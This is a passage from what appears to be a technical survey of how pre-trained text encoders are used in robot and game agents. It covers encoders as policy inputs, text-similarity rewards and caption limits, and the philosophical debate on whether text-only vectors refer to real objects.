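Hill and colleagues compared several ways of turning the command into an input for the policy. One gave every word piece a fixed random vector and averaged them. Others trained a small Transformer from scratch along with the policy, using either whole words or word pieces. A further version took BERT's starting vectors, before any mixing between words, and put a small trained Transformer on top. The rest used all of BERT, either averaged or with an extra attention layer that trained along with the policy. These are the success rates:

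| Language input | Template | Object renamed | Destination renamed | Both renamed | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, averaged | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Whole words, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Word pieces, from scratch | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Word pieces, from scratch, with typo noise | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
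| BERT's starting vectors, with trained layer | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT, with attention over words | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| BERT, with attention over words and image | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, with typo noise | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| People | – | – | – | – | 0.69 |

Every agent mastered the templates, even with random vectors, but their scores differed when the wording changed. If only the moved object has a new name, an agent that recognises the destination but guesses the object would score about 0.33. Averaged BERT scored 0.94, and random vectors scored a surprisingly high 0.59. Shared word pieces may help with pairs like "hairdryer" and "dryer", but they can't fully explain this result, because the agent that learned whole words still scored 0.48.

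Renaming the destination lowers scores more. An agent that recognises the object but guesses between bed and tray would score about 0.5. Averaged BERT scores 0.74, about what an agent would score if it identified the destination half the time and guessed the rest of the time. With random vectors the score drops to 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the unfamiliar word must have disrupted more than the choice of destination.

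One possible reason is that the policy had only two destinations to tell apart, so any difference between the vectors for "bed" and "tray" was enough for training. The policy might have relied on a difference that groups "box" with "bed". The choice of synonym also matters, since the official synonym for "tray" was "box", which is not really a tray.

When both names change, averaged BERT succeeds 57% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, the success rates from the separate tests, 94% and 74%, would give about 70%. The two changes together therefore moved the instruction vector further from anything in the training data than the separate tests suggest. Random vectors fall to 15%, slightly below chance.

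BERT's starting vectors do much worse than full BERT, scoring 0.36 against 0.57 when both names change. Hill and colleagues attribute this to BERT's ability to combine words into phrases. That can't be the only reason, because the gap also appears in the finding task, where the instruction is little more than a noun and the starting vectors scored 0.62 on synonyms, against 0.77 for averaged BERT. BERT's later layers also seem to improve its representation of single words.

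### Typo noise and trainable attention

The ranking changes when people write the instructions. The agent with averaged BERT embeddings scores 0.49, below the 0.56 of an agent with no pre-training. The agent without pre-training had trained with typo noise, in which a program replaces each character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard 1% of the time. "Put a mug on the tray" has 16 letters, so about 15% of its copies would contain a typo.

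Typo noise raised the score of the agent with attention over words and image from 0.43 to 0.70 on human instructions. Part of the gain came from the fact that people make typos. But the agent also improved on tests without typos, from 0.67 to 0.79 on renamed destinations and from 0.47 to 0.70 when both names changed. On renamed objects alone, its score fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.88. A misspelled word breaks into different pieces and gives a different vector for the same task, so the policy has to tolerate some variation in its input, which also helps it with synonyms.

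The trainable attention layer between frozen BERT and the rest of the policy can learn to emphasise the words that matter for the task. The version that includes the image treats features of the camera picture like extra words, so the policy can connect "mug" with something in view. Hill and colleagues found that such a layer spread the object names apart but kept them close to their synonyms. Without typo noise, however, neither version did better overall than plain averaging, perhaps because the extra layer overfitted to the templates.

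With both names changed, one agent scored 0.47 and the other 0.70, although their BERT weights were identical. BERT's vectors must therefore have already contained the information behind the second agent's extra successes, and the first agent's policy had not learned to use it.

### How close to human performance?

The human score comes from five people who had not written any of the instructions and who made 20 attempts each at the game. Their score of 0.69 over 100 attempts has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the agent's 0.70 is indistinguishable from it. People failed mostly because the instructions were unclear, as in "Put a toy on the bed" when every object could be a toy, or because the car and the bus looked alike. Hill and colleagues conclude that their best agents were close to the highest possible score.

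In the finding task, people scored 0.75 and the agent with averaged BERT embeddings scored 0.76. But an agent trained from scratch on whole words with typo noise reached 0.70, since many of the 40 people who named the objects used the training word. Flawed synonyms also lowered scores in the other test, where "flower" replaced "switch" and "flute" replaced "vase". These substitutions would mislead even an agent with perfect English.

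### One verb and two destinations

An agent could do well in the putting task without representing much of the sentence. All the human instructions asked for an object to go on the bed or the tray, so the agent could ignore whether the person wrote "put", "place" or "move". Training included both "on" and "near", but the tests never required "near".

The agent didn't need word order either. Beds and trays never move in this room, so once an instruction mentions a mug and a tray, only one outcome is possible. The agent with averaged random vectors received the same input for "put the mug on the tray" and "put the tray on the mug", and it still scored 0.99 on the templates. A test with two movable objects that can each go on the other would have shown whether the BERT agents could tell which one to put on top.

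The instructions also contained no colours, sizes or conditions such as "without touching the bed". The results are strong evidence that a frozen encoder can generalise to new names for familiar objects, but not that a policy can use the rest of a sentence's meaning.

### More verbs, and a poor result for BERT

Silva, Moorman and colleagues (2021), in *LANCON-LEARN*, tried a wider range of actions. They trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, with five written commands for each, and tested it on tasks outside the training set. Their main version used GloVe, a set of pre-trained word vectors similar to word2vec, and a small trained network that processed the words in order. The policy had several general-purpose modules that received only the state of the scene, and the instruction vector determined how much each module contributed.

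Two of the six new tasks involved pressing a button. In imitation learning, all six versions of the agent scored 100% on one of them, including versions with one-hot codes or random goal vectors. Silva and colleagues found that the agents with codes or random goal vectors treated every new task as a button press, much as a robot that stands still by default would pass a test of "halt". The other four tasks involved pushing something, and there the average success rates were:

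| Goal input | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words in order | 59% | 24% |
| GloVe, averaged | 41% | 14% |
| One-hot codes | 24% | 6% |
| BERT | 5% | 8% |

In imitation learning, BERT did worse than one-hot codes on both the new tasks and the training tasks. Silva and colleagues used the vector of BERT's opening [CLS] token as the goal, a vector that Devlin and colleagues had warned about. Hill and colleagues got good results with BERT by averaging all its word vectors, so the choice of vector probably explains some of the difference. It is also unclear whether words in order did better than averaged GloVe vectors because of word order or because of the extra network, which was trained along with the policy.

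"Open the door" and "Open the drawer" started with similar vectors, although the arm has to move quite differently for each. By the end of training, the network had moved their vectors apart.

### Colours, shapes and the CLIP text encoder

Colour words present the same problem, because "red" and "blue" fit most of the same sentences. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) tested whether an encoder that has learned from pictures helps, using the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

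Their simulated agent received an instruction such as "red sphere" and had to walk to the right one of four objects. There were five colours and five shapes. The agent trained on 20 of the 25 combinations, and the other five served as a test. Every colour and every shape appeared in training, so the test was about combining familiar words. Reaching the target earned 10 points, and mistakes cost points. Lin and colleagues counted how many thousand attempts the agent needed before it averaged at least 9 points:

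| Text input | Trained combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot codes | 67 | 95 |
| Vectors learned from scratch | 116 | 186 |
| BERT, frozen | 109 | more than 200 |
| CLIP, frozen | 56 | 73 |

The agent using BERT had reached 8.5 points on the new combinations when training stopped at 200,000 attempts. BERT's vectors therefore contained much of the difference between the colours, but the policy was slow to learn to use it. Lin and colleagues plotted the instructions after 50,000 attempts and found that BERT's still overlapped heavily, while CLIP's formed an orderly grid of colours and shapes.

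CLIP's lead over one-hot codes is smaller than its lead over BERT. The codes had an advantage here because the agent received separate codes for colour and shape. It didn't have to tell the two apart within the instruction, and it could handle new combinations, unlike an agent with a single code for each task. But one-hot codes have no entry for a new word. When Lin and colleagues introduced five unfamiliar colours, including cyan and purple, the CLIP agent averaged 6.9 points without further training.

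CLIP's training on images may not explain the whole difference, because CLIP and BERT also differ in their training text and in how they form a sentence vector, and the instructions were only two words long. Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, compared seven encoders without fine-tuning them, on a simulated arm that had to carry out up to five instructions in a row. The arm completed an average of 2.03 instructions with BERT and 2.42 with CLIP. The CLIP version also used CLIP's image encoder, so the gain may not come from the text encoder.

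The best result, 2.64, came from a small text-only encoder trained on paraphrases. Mees and colleagues also tested two larger encoders before and after extra training to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The extra training raised one encoder's score from 2.21 to 2.50 and the other's from 1.92 to 2.24. These are the cleanest comparisons of the group because only the training changed. They suggest that masked-word training alone produces poor instruction vectors, and that training on whole sentences can partly correct them without any pictures. Mees and colleagues still thought that instructions about coloured blocks, which differ by a single word, would benefit from fine-tuning the encoder on the robot's own actions.

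### Frozen encoders in larger robot policies

Google's robotics researchers used frozen sentence encoders in a series of increasingly large systems. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) used a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door and some buttons. People operated the arm for about seven hours without a set task, and annotators later wrote instructions for 10,000 short clips. On about 15,000 instructions with synonyms absent from training, the arm succeeded 38% of the time when it learned language from scratch, and 60% with a frozen encoder pre-trained on text in many languages. The underlying tasks were all familiar, so the gain came from handling new wordings.

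BC-Z applied this approach to real robot arms in 2022. The robot could also be instructed with a video of a person doing the task, which a separate encoder turned into a vector of the same size as the sentence vectors. Jang and colleagues trained this encoder on nearly 19,000 videos, using the sentence vectors as targets. On tasks outside the training data, the robot succeeded 32% of the time with sentences and 4% with videos.

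*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) scaled up the method. Thirteen robots collected about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months in office kitchens and a replica of one. The resulting policy carried out more than 700 instructions with a 97% success rate. Because it had been trained on these instructions, the success rate is weak evidence about the sentence encoder.

In both systems the instruction affects how the robot processes the camera image. An image network produces many feature maps, each of which might respond to something like an edge or a colour. If x is the value of one feature, a so-called FiLM layer replaces it with

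x′ = (1 + γ(z)) x + β(z)

where z is the instruction vector, and γ and β are functions learned in training. An instruction about a green can could then strengthen the features that respond to green. Brohan and colleagues set γ and β to zero at the start, so that the added layers left the pre-trained image network unchanged until training gave them a use. The instruction acts on every new image, so it can't fade during the movement as it could in the early word2vec robots.

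RT-1's successor, RT-2, was a vision-language-action model, which is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), it learned from both web data and robot data.

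## Comparing a goal with a written description of what happened, 2022 to 2026

Besides supplying an input to the policy, as in the last section, sentence encoders can compare the goal with a written description of what the agent has done or plans to do. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings then determines the next action or the reward. This works only if the similarity scores are informative and the description mentions whatever matters for the goal.

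### How Sentence-BERT makes cosine similarity usable

BERT scores the similarity of two sentences well when it processes them together, because attention can compare them word by word. An encoder used this way, called a cross-encoder, produces a score for each pair but no vector for each sentence, so every new pair needs another run. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. With one vector per sentence, the same search takes about five seconds.

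They first checked whether BERT's own vectors would do. On seven datasets in which sentence pairs have similarity ratings, they measured how closely the ranking by cosine agreed with the ranking by rating, where 100 means perfect agreement:

| Sentence vector | Agreement |
|---|---|
| BERT, opening marker | 29 |
| BERT, averaged | 55 |
| GloVe, averaged | 61 |
| Sentence-BERT | 75 |

When compared by cosine similarity, BERT's averaged vectors did worse than GloVe's, which ignore word order and context. But when Reimers and Gurevych trained simple classifiers on the vectors, for tasks such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, averaged BERT scored 85% and GloVe 82%. They point out that cosine similarity, unlike a trained classifier, treats all the numbers in a vector alike.

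Suppose the first number in every sentence's vector is large, and two unrelated sentences have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. A classifier or a policy can learn to ignore the first number, which may be why Hill's agents did well with averaged BERT vectors as an input.

Sentence-BERT is BERT with some further training on about a million sentence pairs. Each pair has one of three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The same network encodes the two sentences separately and averages the word vectors of each, giving u and v. A small classifier then predicts the label from

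softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

where |u − v| lists the absolute differences between matching numbers, W holds the classifier's weights, and softmax turns its three scores into probabilities. Training adjusts both the classifier and the encoder. Afterwards only the encoder is needed, and its vectors can be compared by cosine.

The difference term matters most. Without it, agreement with the ratings on a development set fell from 81 to 66. Reimers and Gurevych also describe a contrastive version for data that comes in threes, with a sentence a, a matching sentence p and a non-matching sentence n. It minimises

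max(|a − p| − |a − n| + 1, 0)

which reaches zero once p is closer to a than n is, by a margin of at least 1.

### Replacing plan steps with available actions

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues used this kind of encoder to turn a language model's plans into steps a simulated character could carry out. They asked GPT-3 and Codex, a related model trained on code, to write plans for household tasks such as "make breakfast". Their simulator, VirtualHome, accepts only 47,522 exact steps, built from 42 basic actions and the objects they apply to, and a step such as "microwave the chocolate milk" isn't one of them.

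For each step, their program asks the language model for several phrasings â and chooses the available action a with the highest value of

cos(f(â), f(a)) + βP(â)

Here f is the encoder, P(â) is the average log probability the language model gives the words of the phrasing, and β sets the weight of P(â). The program adds the chosen action to the plan before prompting the model for the next step, so the model continues from what the character will actually do. The plan ends if the best score falls below a cut-off.

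An executable plan had to use only available steps and follow the simulator's physical rules, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Ten people also judged whether each plan would complete its task.

| Plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, matched to actions | 73% | 66% |
| Codex, free text | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, matched to actions | 79% | 55% |
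| Written by people in VirtualHome's format | 100% | 70% |

Matching made most of the plans executable, but correctness fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so either drop alone could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues found two main causes. The encoder badly handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", for which no single action exists. Some plans also ended too early, partly because VirtualHome lacked a necessary action, which a better encoder would not fix. Even plans that people wrote in the same format reached only 70% correctness.

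The final method also chose the prompt's example by finding the known task whose name was most similar to the new one, such as "Shave" for "Apply lotion". With this and the step-by-step procedure but no matching, 31% of Codex's plans were executable. Adding matching raised this to 79%. With averaged GloVe vectors in place of the sentence encoder, only 47% were executable. Larger sentence encoders were not consistently better than smaller ones.

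The match gives no information about the state of the room. *TESS* (2026) describes two successors, Re-Prompting and CAPE, which give the language model feedback when an action can't be executed so that it can plan again. Some newer agents don't need the matching step. In *HiPER* (2026), the prompt for the household simulator ALFWorld lists the currently allowed actions and instructs the model to copy one word for word.

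### Rewards for goals that a language model suggests

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used text similarity as a reward. Their method, ELLM, is for an agent that explores before anyone has given it a task. ELLM rewards the agent for doing things that a language model suggests as sensible. Other exploration methods reward anything new, much of which is useless.

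At each step, a program describes the scene in words, for example "You see plant, tree, and skeleton." The language model might suggest "eat plant", "chop tree" and "attack skeleton". After the agent acts, a captioner describes what it did. If c is this caption, g₁ to g_k are the suggested goals and E is a Sentence-BERT encoder, the program computes

s = max(cos(E(c), E(g₁)), …, cos(E(c), E(g_k)))

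The reward is s if s is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. The agent needs to fulfil only one of the suggestions. The program also removes goals that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. When Du and colleagues left this step out, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals.

Suppose an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, has already chopped a tree, so "chop tree" has been removed from the suggestions, leaving "chop grass" and "drink water". The agent chops another tree and the caption reads "You chopped a tree." If the caption's cosine is 0.64 with "chop grass" and 0.15 with "drink water" (made-up scores), then s is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent earns 0.64 for chopping grass, which it hasn't done. Because the formula takes the maximum, each additional suggestion makes this kind of mistaken reward more likely.

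Du and colleagues observed this confusion when they used a captioner trained on human descriptions and a threshold of 0.5. Chopping a tree usually triggered the reward for "chop grass". Chopping grass never triggered it, because doing so yields a sapling, and people had described it with captions such as "You collected a sapling from the ground."

The two errors have different causes. The caption "You chopped a tree" identifies the object as a tree, but the comparison gave that information too little weight. The sapling caption omits the chopping, and a general-purpose encoder is unlikely to have learned the game's rule linking grass to saplings. Raising the threshold might remove the first error, but it would make the second worse.

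### Results in Crafter and Housekeep

The original Crafter has an all-purpose "do" action that attacks a zombie or drinks water, depending on what is in front of the character. Du and colleagues made the game harder by replacing this action with verb-noun combinations, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260, including nonsensical ones such as "drink skeleton". They also made it easier by letting the agent do more damage to enemies and by reducing the wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to one. Undoing these two simplifications did not change the ranking of the methods.

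With no reward from the game, the ELLM agent unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three. An agent unlocked nine when a program suggested every sensible goal and checked the results exactly. Some of the gap between six and nine comes from the language model's suggestions. For instance, the model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone.

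These scores are weak evidence about text similarity, because the captions came straight from the agent's actions. If the agent chopped a tree, the caption was "chop tree", and the prompt led the language model to write its goals in the same form. The goal and caption in a correct match were therefore often identical, with a cosine similarity of 1. Checking for identical phrases would probably have found most of the matches.

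The second environment, Housekeep, simulates a robot that tidies a room by moving five misplaced objects. The language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether each object belonged in each place, and the simulator again supplied the captions. During exploration, ELLM placed more objects correctly than the other methods in three of four rooms. Its success rates were much higher in the two rooms where the language model recognised more than 85% of the correct places than in the two where it recognised 50% and 67%. The quality of the suggestions seems to have mattered a good deal, even with exact captions.

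Matching was harder with the captioner that Du and colleagues trained on 847 human captions and 900 synthetic ones, all for Crafter. People describe the same event in different ways, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. The reward missed 11% of real achievements on average. It also often credited achievements that had not happened, especially when their names shared words such as "wood" or "collect". *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) later found such false positives more harmful than missed rewards. The ELLM agent unlocked fewer achievements than with exact captions but still did fairly well.

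This captioner used information from the simulator that a robot would not have. Besides the images, it received data on how the agent's inventory and the objects in view had changed. The simulator also determined which actions had succeeded, and the captioner described only those. The experiment therefore tests how ELLM handles varied wording more than how it handles incorrect descriptions of what happened.

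### What a caption leaves out

An agent can't earn a reward for something the caption omits. Crafter's scene descriptions list the kinds of object in view but not how many there are. One later task required the agent to plant two plants in a row, and Du and colleagues note that it could not have learned this during exploration because the captioner could not describe rows. Similarly, if the goal is "put the mug on the tray without spilling" and the caption gives only the mug's location, the agent gets the same score whether or not it spills, whichever encoder compares the texts.

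Captions can also describe more than the agent achieved. In Crafter, an action counted as successful if the agent attempted it in front of the right object, so the agent was sometimes rewarded for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, which is impossible in the game.

A simulator can produce captions directly from its own records of every object, but with a real camera, a model has to write them from the image. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer et al., 2026) tested captioning from images on simulated robot tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. A vision-language model captioned frames from successful attempts, and a small sentence encoder scored each caption against a goal such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". The score should rise with each frame as the task advances.

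The score rose in 12 of 18 cases, compared with about nine expected from random scores. The captioner sometimes described progress that hadn't happened, such as a peg being "partially inserted" while it lay on the table. If the goal was phrased as a command, the captioner tended to repeat its wording even before the robot had started. Zhang and colleagues then told the captioner to report only actions that were visibly complete, and to write "No actions completed" if it was unsure. It wrote that for every frame, and the score never rose.

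The encoder also added errors by giving similar vectors to captions with different meanings. Zhang and colleagues dropped the captions in favor of comparing the images directly with the goal text. This got 13 of 18 cases right, barely more than with captions, but took about 5 milliseconds per frame, while captioning took 2 seconds.

### Where text matching survives

Agents still use text similarity to look things up. *Continual Quadruped Robots Coordination via Semantic Skill Discovery* (2026) describes four-legged robots that store each learned skill with a written description and retrieve it by comparing embeddings. The robots retrieved the intended skill for 41 of 42 test instructions, and the skill for a closely related task for the other. Retrieving a skill is easier than setting a reward, because the right description only has to be closer to the instruction than the other descriptions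 are. When the robots had no skill for the exact task, the closest description did not always belong to the skill that worked best.

Some agents still use fixed thresholds. The software agent in *Search2Skill* (2026) retrieves up to three stored skills and discards any with a similarity below 0.50. It then sees the names of the remaining skills and when to use them, so a poor match does not necessarily determine what it does.

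Some researchers give the agent the goal's embedding as an input but base the reward on a separate check for success. The agent in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) plays the game Craftax and receives its goal through a frozen language encoder. Its reward is 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for an outcome whose description is merely similar to the goal.

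### Asking a language model to judge

When no program can check success, a model can take the goal and the description together as input. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with cosine similarity. The test used written plans that achieve a goal, with unrelated steps added at the end. Each method scored the text up to the end of each step, and it was correct if its best score came exactly where the real plan ended.

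| Method | Robot plans | WikiHow plans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 12% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 29% | 36% |
| Reranker | 66% | 48% |
| Trained critic | 73% | 48% |

The reranker is a language model that reads both texts at once, as a cross-encoder does. It and the embedding model each have 8 billion parameters. The critic has only 1 billion, but Chen and colleagues trained it to recognise progress towards a goal. On the robot plans, comparing a single vector for the goal with another for the plan was a poor way to tell when the plan was complete. Smaller embedding models did about as well as the large one, so size was not the obstacle.

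The judge's accuracy still depends on what the text contains. On descriptions of kitchen videos, the critic found the right point 90% of the time when the text reported the result of each action, and 64% of the time when the text listed only the actions.

In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robot videos. In one call, a model describes the video without access to the instruction, which prevents the kind of echo that Zhang and colleagues observed. In a second call, a model writes down what success would look like and scores the description against it.

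Hiding the instruction from the describer meant that its description could omit objects that mattered. Memmel and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The result was 0.56 when a model watched the video and wrote a success criterion in a single call, and 0.46 when this was split into two calls. It rose to 0.63 when the describer first received a list of objects in the scene. The list included irrelevant objects so that it didn't give away the task.

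In one test on a real robot arm, the instruction was "put the fruit in the bowl", but the policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. The new method gave zero reward to attempts with the cone, and after about 90 minutes of training the robot succeeded every time. Another method, which used a model's probability that the video matched the instruction, rewarded attempts with both the cone and the banana, and the success rate stayed at 5%.

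Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can be no more precise than the description. Exact distances and spatial relations are hard to put into words, so a robot that must place a mug two centimetres from the edge of a tray may get little guidance from a written account of its attempt.

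## Whether vectors learned from text alone refer to things, 2020 to 2026

Researchers disagree about whether a vector for "mug" learned only from text refers to mugs or only reflects how people use the word. The dispute continues Harnad's work on symbol grounding, but since 2020 it has centred on language models. It has led to experiments that compare the structure of word vectors with the structure of colours, directions and objects. Those experiments give some idea of how much a robot still has to learn once it has the vector.

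### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. When somebody says "Open the window!", i concerns a real window. Text contains expressions but no record of the intentions behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can show how the two pair up.

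In Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and treats them as roughly interchangeable. But it has never seen anything on the islands, so if it were shown a coconut, a rope and a nail, it couldn't tell which one the word "coconut" refers to.

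The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk, because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can't build one, but messages about coconuts and ropes resemble earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" The octopus sends the same reply, and A accepts it because she assumes a person wrote it and meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because a useful answer requires connecting the words with actual sticks and bears.

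The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction of what text-trained models could write. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière note that newer models often give plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults. They therefore consider a version of the story in which the humans never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. Even that octopus could not pick out the coconut, which is the part of the story that matters most for a robot.

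Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on English text and on a huge collection of photos without captions. The model couldn't say how many dogs are jumping in a photo, because nothing in its training connected the word "dog" with any photo. They admit that the test is unfair, but say that this is the point, because it shows what the training data lacks.

Their argument does not cover systems that use a text model as one component and then train on a task that supplies more than form. They allow that whatever the text model has captured might help such a system learn meaning. The SHIFTT agent from 2020 seems to qualify, because its rewards paired words with things.

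### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume, but don't show, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although we can't point to an example of either. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus, and people once used the two names without knowing that they referred to the same thing. Hill also led the SHIFTT experiments.

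"Meaning without reference in large language models" (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that reference doesn't settle the meaning of even ordinary nouns. Postage stamps could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Although nobody has considered all these cases in advance, we would still call each of them a stamp if people paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, "postage stamp" gets most of its meaning from its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role.

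Text can reveal conceptual roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role and concede that the octopus lacks other parts, such as knowing what a coconut looks like.

The two sides largely agree about what the octopus can do, but disagree about whether its knowledge of how "coconut" relates to other words amounts to meaning. A robot fetching a mug needs reference either way, since it has to end up holding the right object. Conceptual roles can still save it time. For example, the agent that used its shower skill to look for a bathtub benefited from a relation between words that came entirely from text.

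*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes another argument to Mandelkern and Linzen. We can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or to the mathematician Peano without having perceived either because we belong to a community that uses the names. A model trained on the community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. This could make the octopus's word "coconut" refer to coconuts, but it would not help the octopus find one. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

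### Colour words and perceived colours

If text reveals how concepts relate, the distances between word vectors should resemble the relations between the things themselves. Colours are convenient for testing this because psychologists have measured how similar they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. Its three coordinates are lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. The researchers had 51 one-word names for each of 330 colour samples and kept the 18 most common names.

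To get a vector for each colour name, they averaged the output of text-trained models such as BERT over 366 sentences like "the skirt is red". They then compared how similar each pair of names was in the model with how similar the two colours look. Their measure was Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means its vectors match human vision on which of two colours is more like a third about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

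FastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector, did almost as well, at 0.23. Plain statistics on which words occur within three words of each other scored 0.17. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, none of the models showed a significant match.

Text therefore contains some information about how colours look, but these vectors capture it only roughly. In both BERT and CIELAB, the closest neighbours of "violet" include purple, lavender and pink, but the order of colours within such clusters didn't consistently match between the two. The humanoid robot that took "olive" for a kind of red had a similar problem with its word2vec vectors.

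The results of Abdou and colleagues' second test look much stronger. They trained a linear map (a single matrix) to convert the models' vectors into CIELAB coordinates. With BERT's vectors, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation between colours than it did in a control with randomly swapped coordinates.

This figure is hard to interpret because the linear map was never tested on an unfamiliar word. The vector for each colour sample was a weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given it, so the test samples mostly had the same names as the training samples. The map could learn where "red" and "violet" belong from the training samples, and random vectors for the 18 names might have done well too. A very small version of BERT gives this some support. Its similarities hardly matched those of the colours, with a τ of at most 0.08, but it still scored 73 points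 with the linear map. The τ of 0.24 is probably the better guide to what BERT learned from text.

### Which way is north?

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a language model could apply words that its examples had not covered. They wrote small grids as text, with a single 1 among zeros, so that a 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast". They prompted the model with labelled grids followed by a new grid to label, and did not change its weights. In the easier test, the right word had appeared in the examples with other grids. In the harder one it had not, so a model might see examples of north and east and then have to name south. They also tested colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue.

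The models might simply have remembered such grids and colour codes from the web. To check, Patel and Pavlick built rotated worlds, in which "north" might point east and "east" south, so that the directions kept their relations to each other. For words like "left" and "right", they swapped the two. In random worlds, they assigned the labels arbitrarily. The largest model, GPT-3, gave these shares of correct answers:

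| Task | Guessing among the relevant words | True world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up etc., seen in examples | 16% | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Compass words, seen in examples | 13% | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Left, right, up etc., not seen | 16% | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass words, not seen | 13% | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours, not seen | 0% | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did about twice as well as guessing on the direction words missing from its examples. The right word was among its top three answers at least 60% of the time. Four smaller models, the largest with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, did no better than guessing on directions in the true world.

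The colour result deserves less weight. An answer counted as correct if it contained part of the colour's name, so "blue" was accepted for "navy blue". In the setup that Patel and Pavlick illustrate, the examples already included the primary colours.

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one. This suggests that it had learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and that the examples then determined which way they pointed. Among the four main compass points, north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and every other pair is at right angles. Eight arrangements of the four words around a compass fit these relations (four rotations and the mirror image of each). An example of north leaves two of them, because east could still be on either side, and adding an example of east leaves one.

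The relations reduce the number of words that someone has to demonstrate from four to two, but they can't reduce it to zero. Text contains other facts about the east, such as that the sun rises there, but these help an agent only if it can already connect "sun" with something its sensors register. GPT-3 had no sensors and received even the grids as text. The experiment shows that the structures fit together, but a robot would also have to find the directions in its camera images.

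### Maps from images and from moving objects

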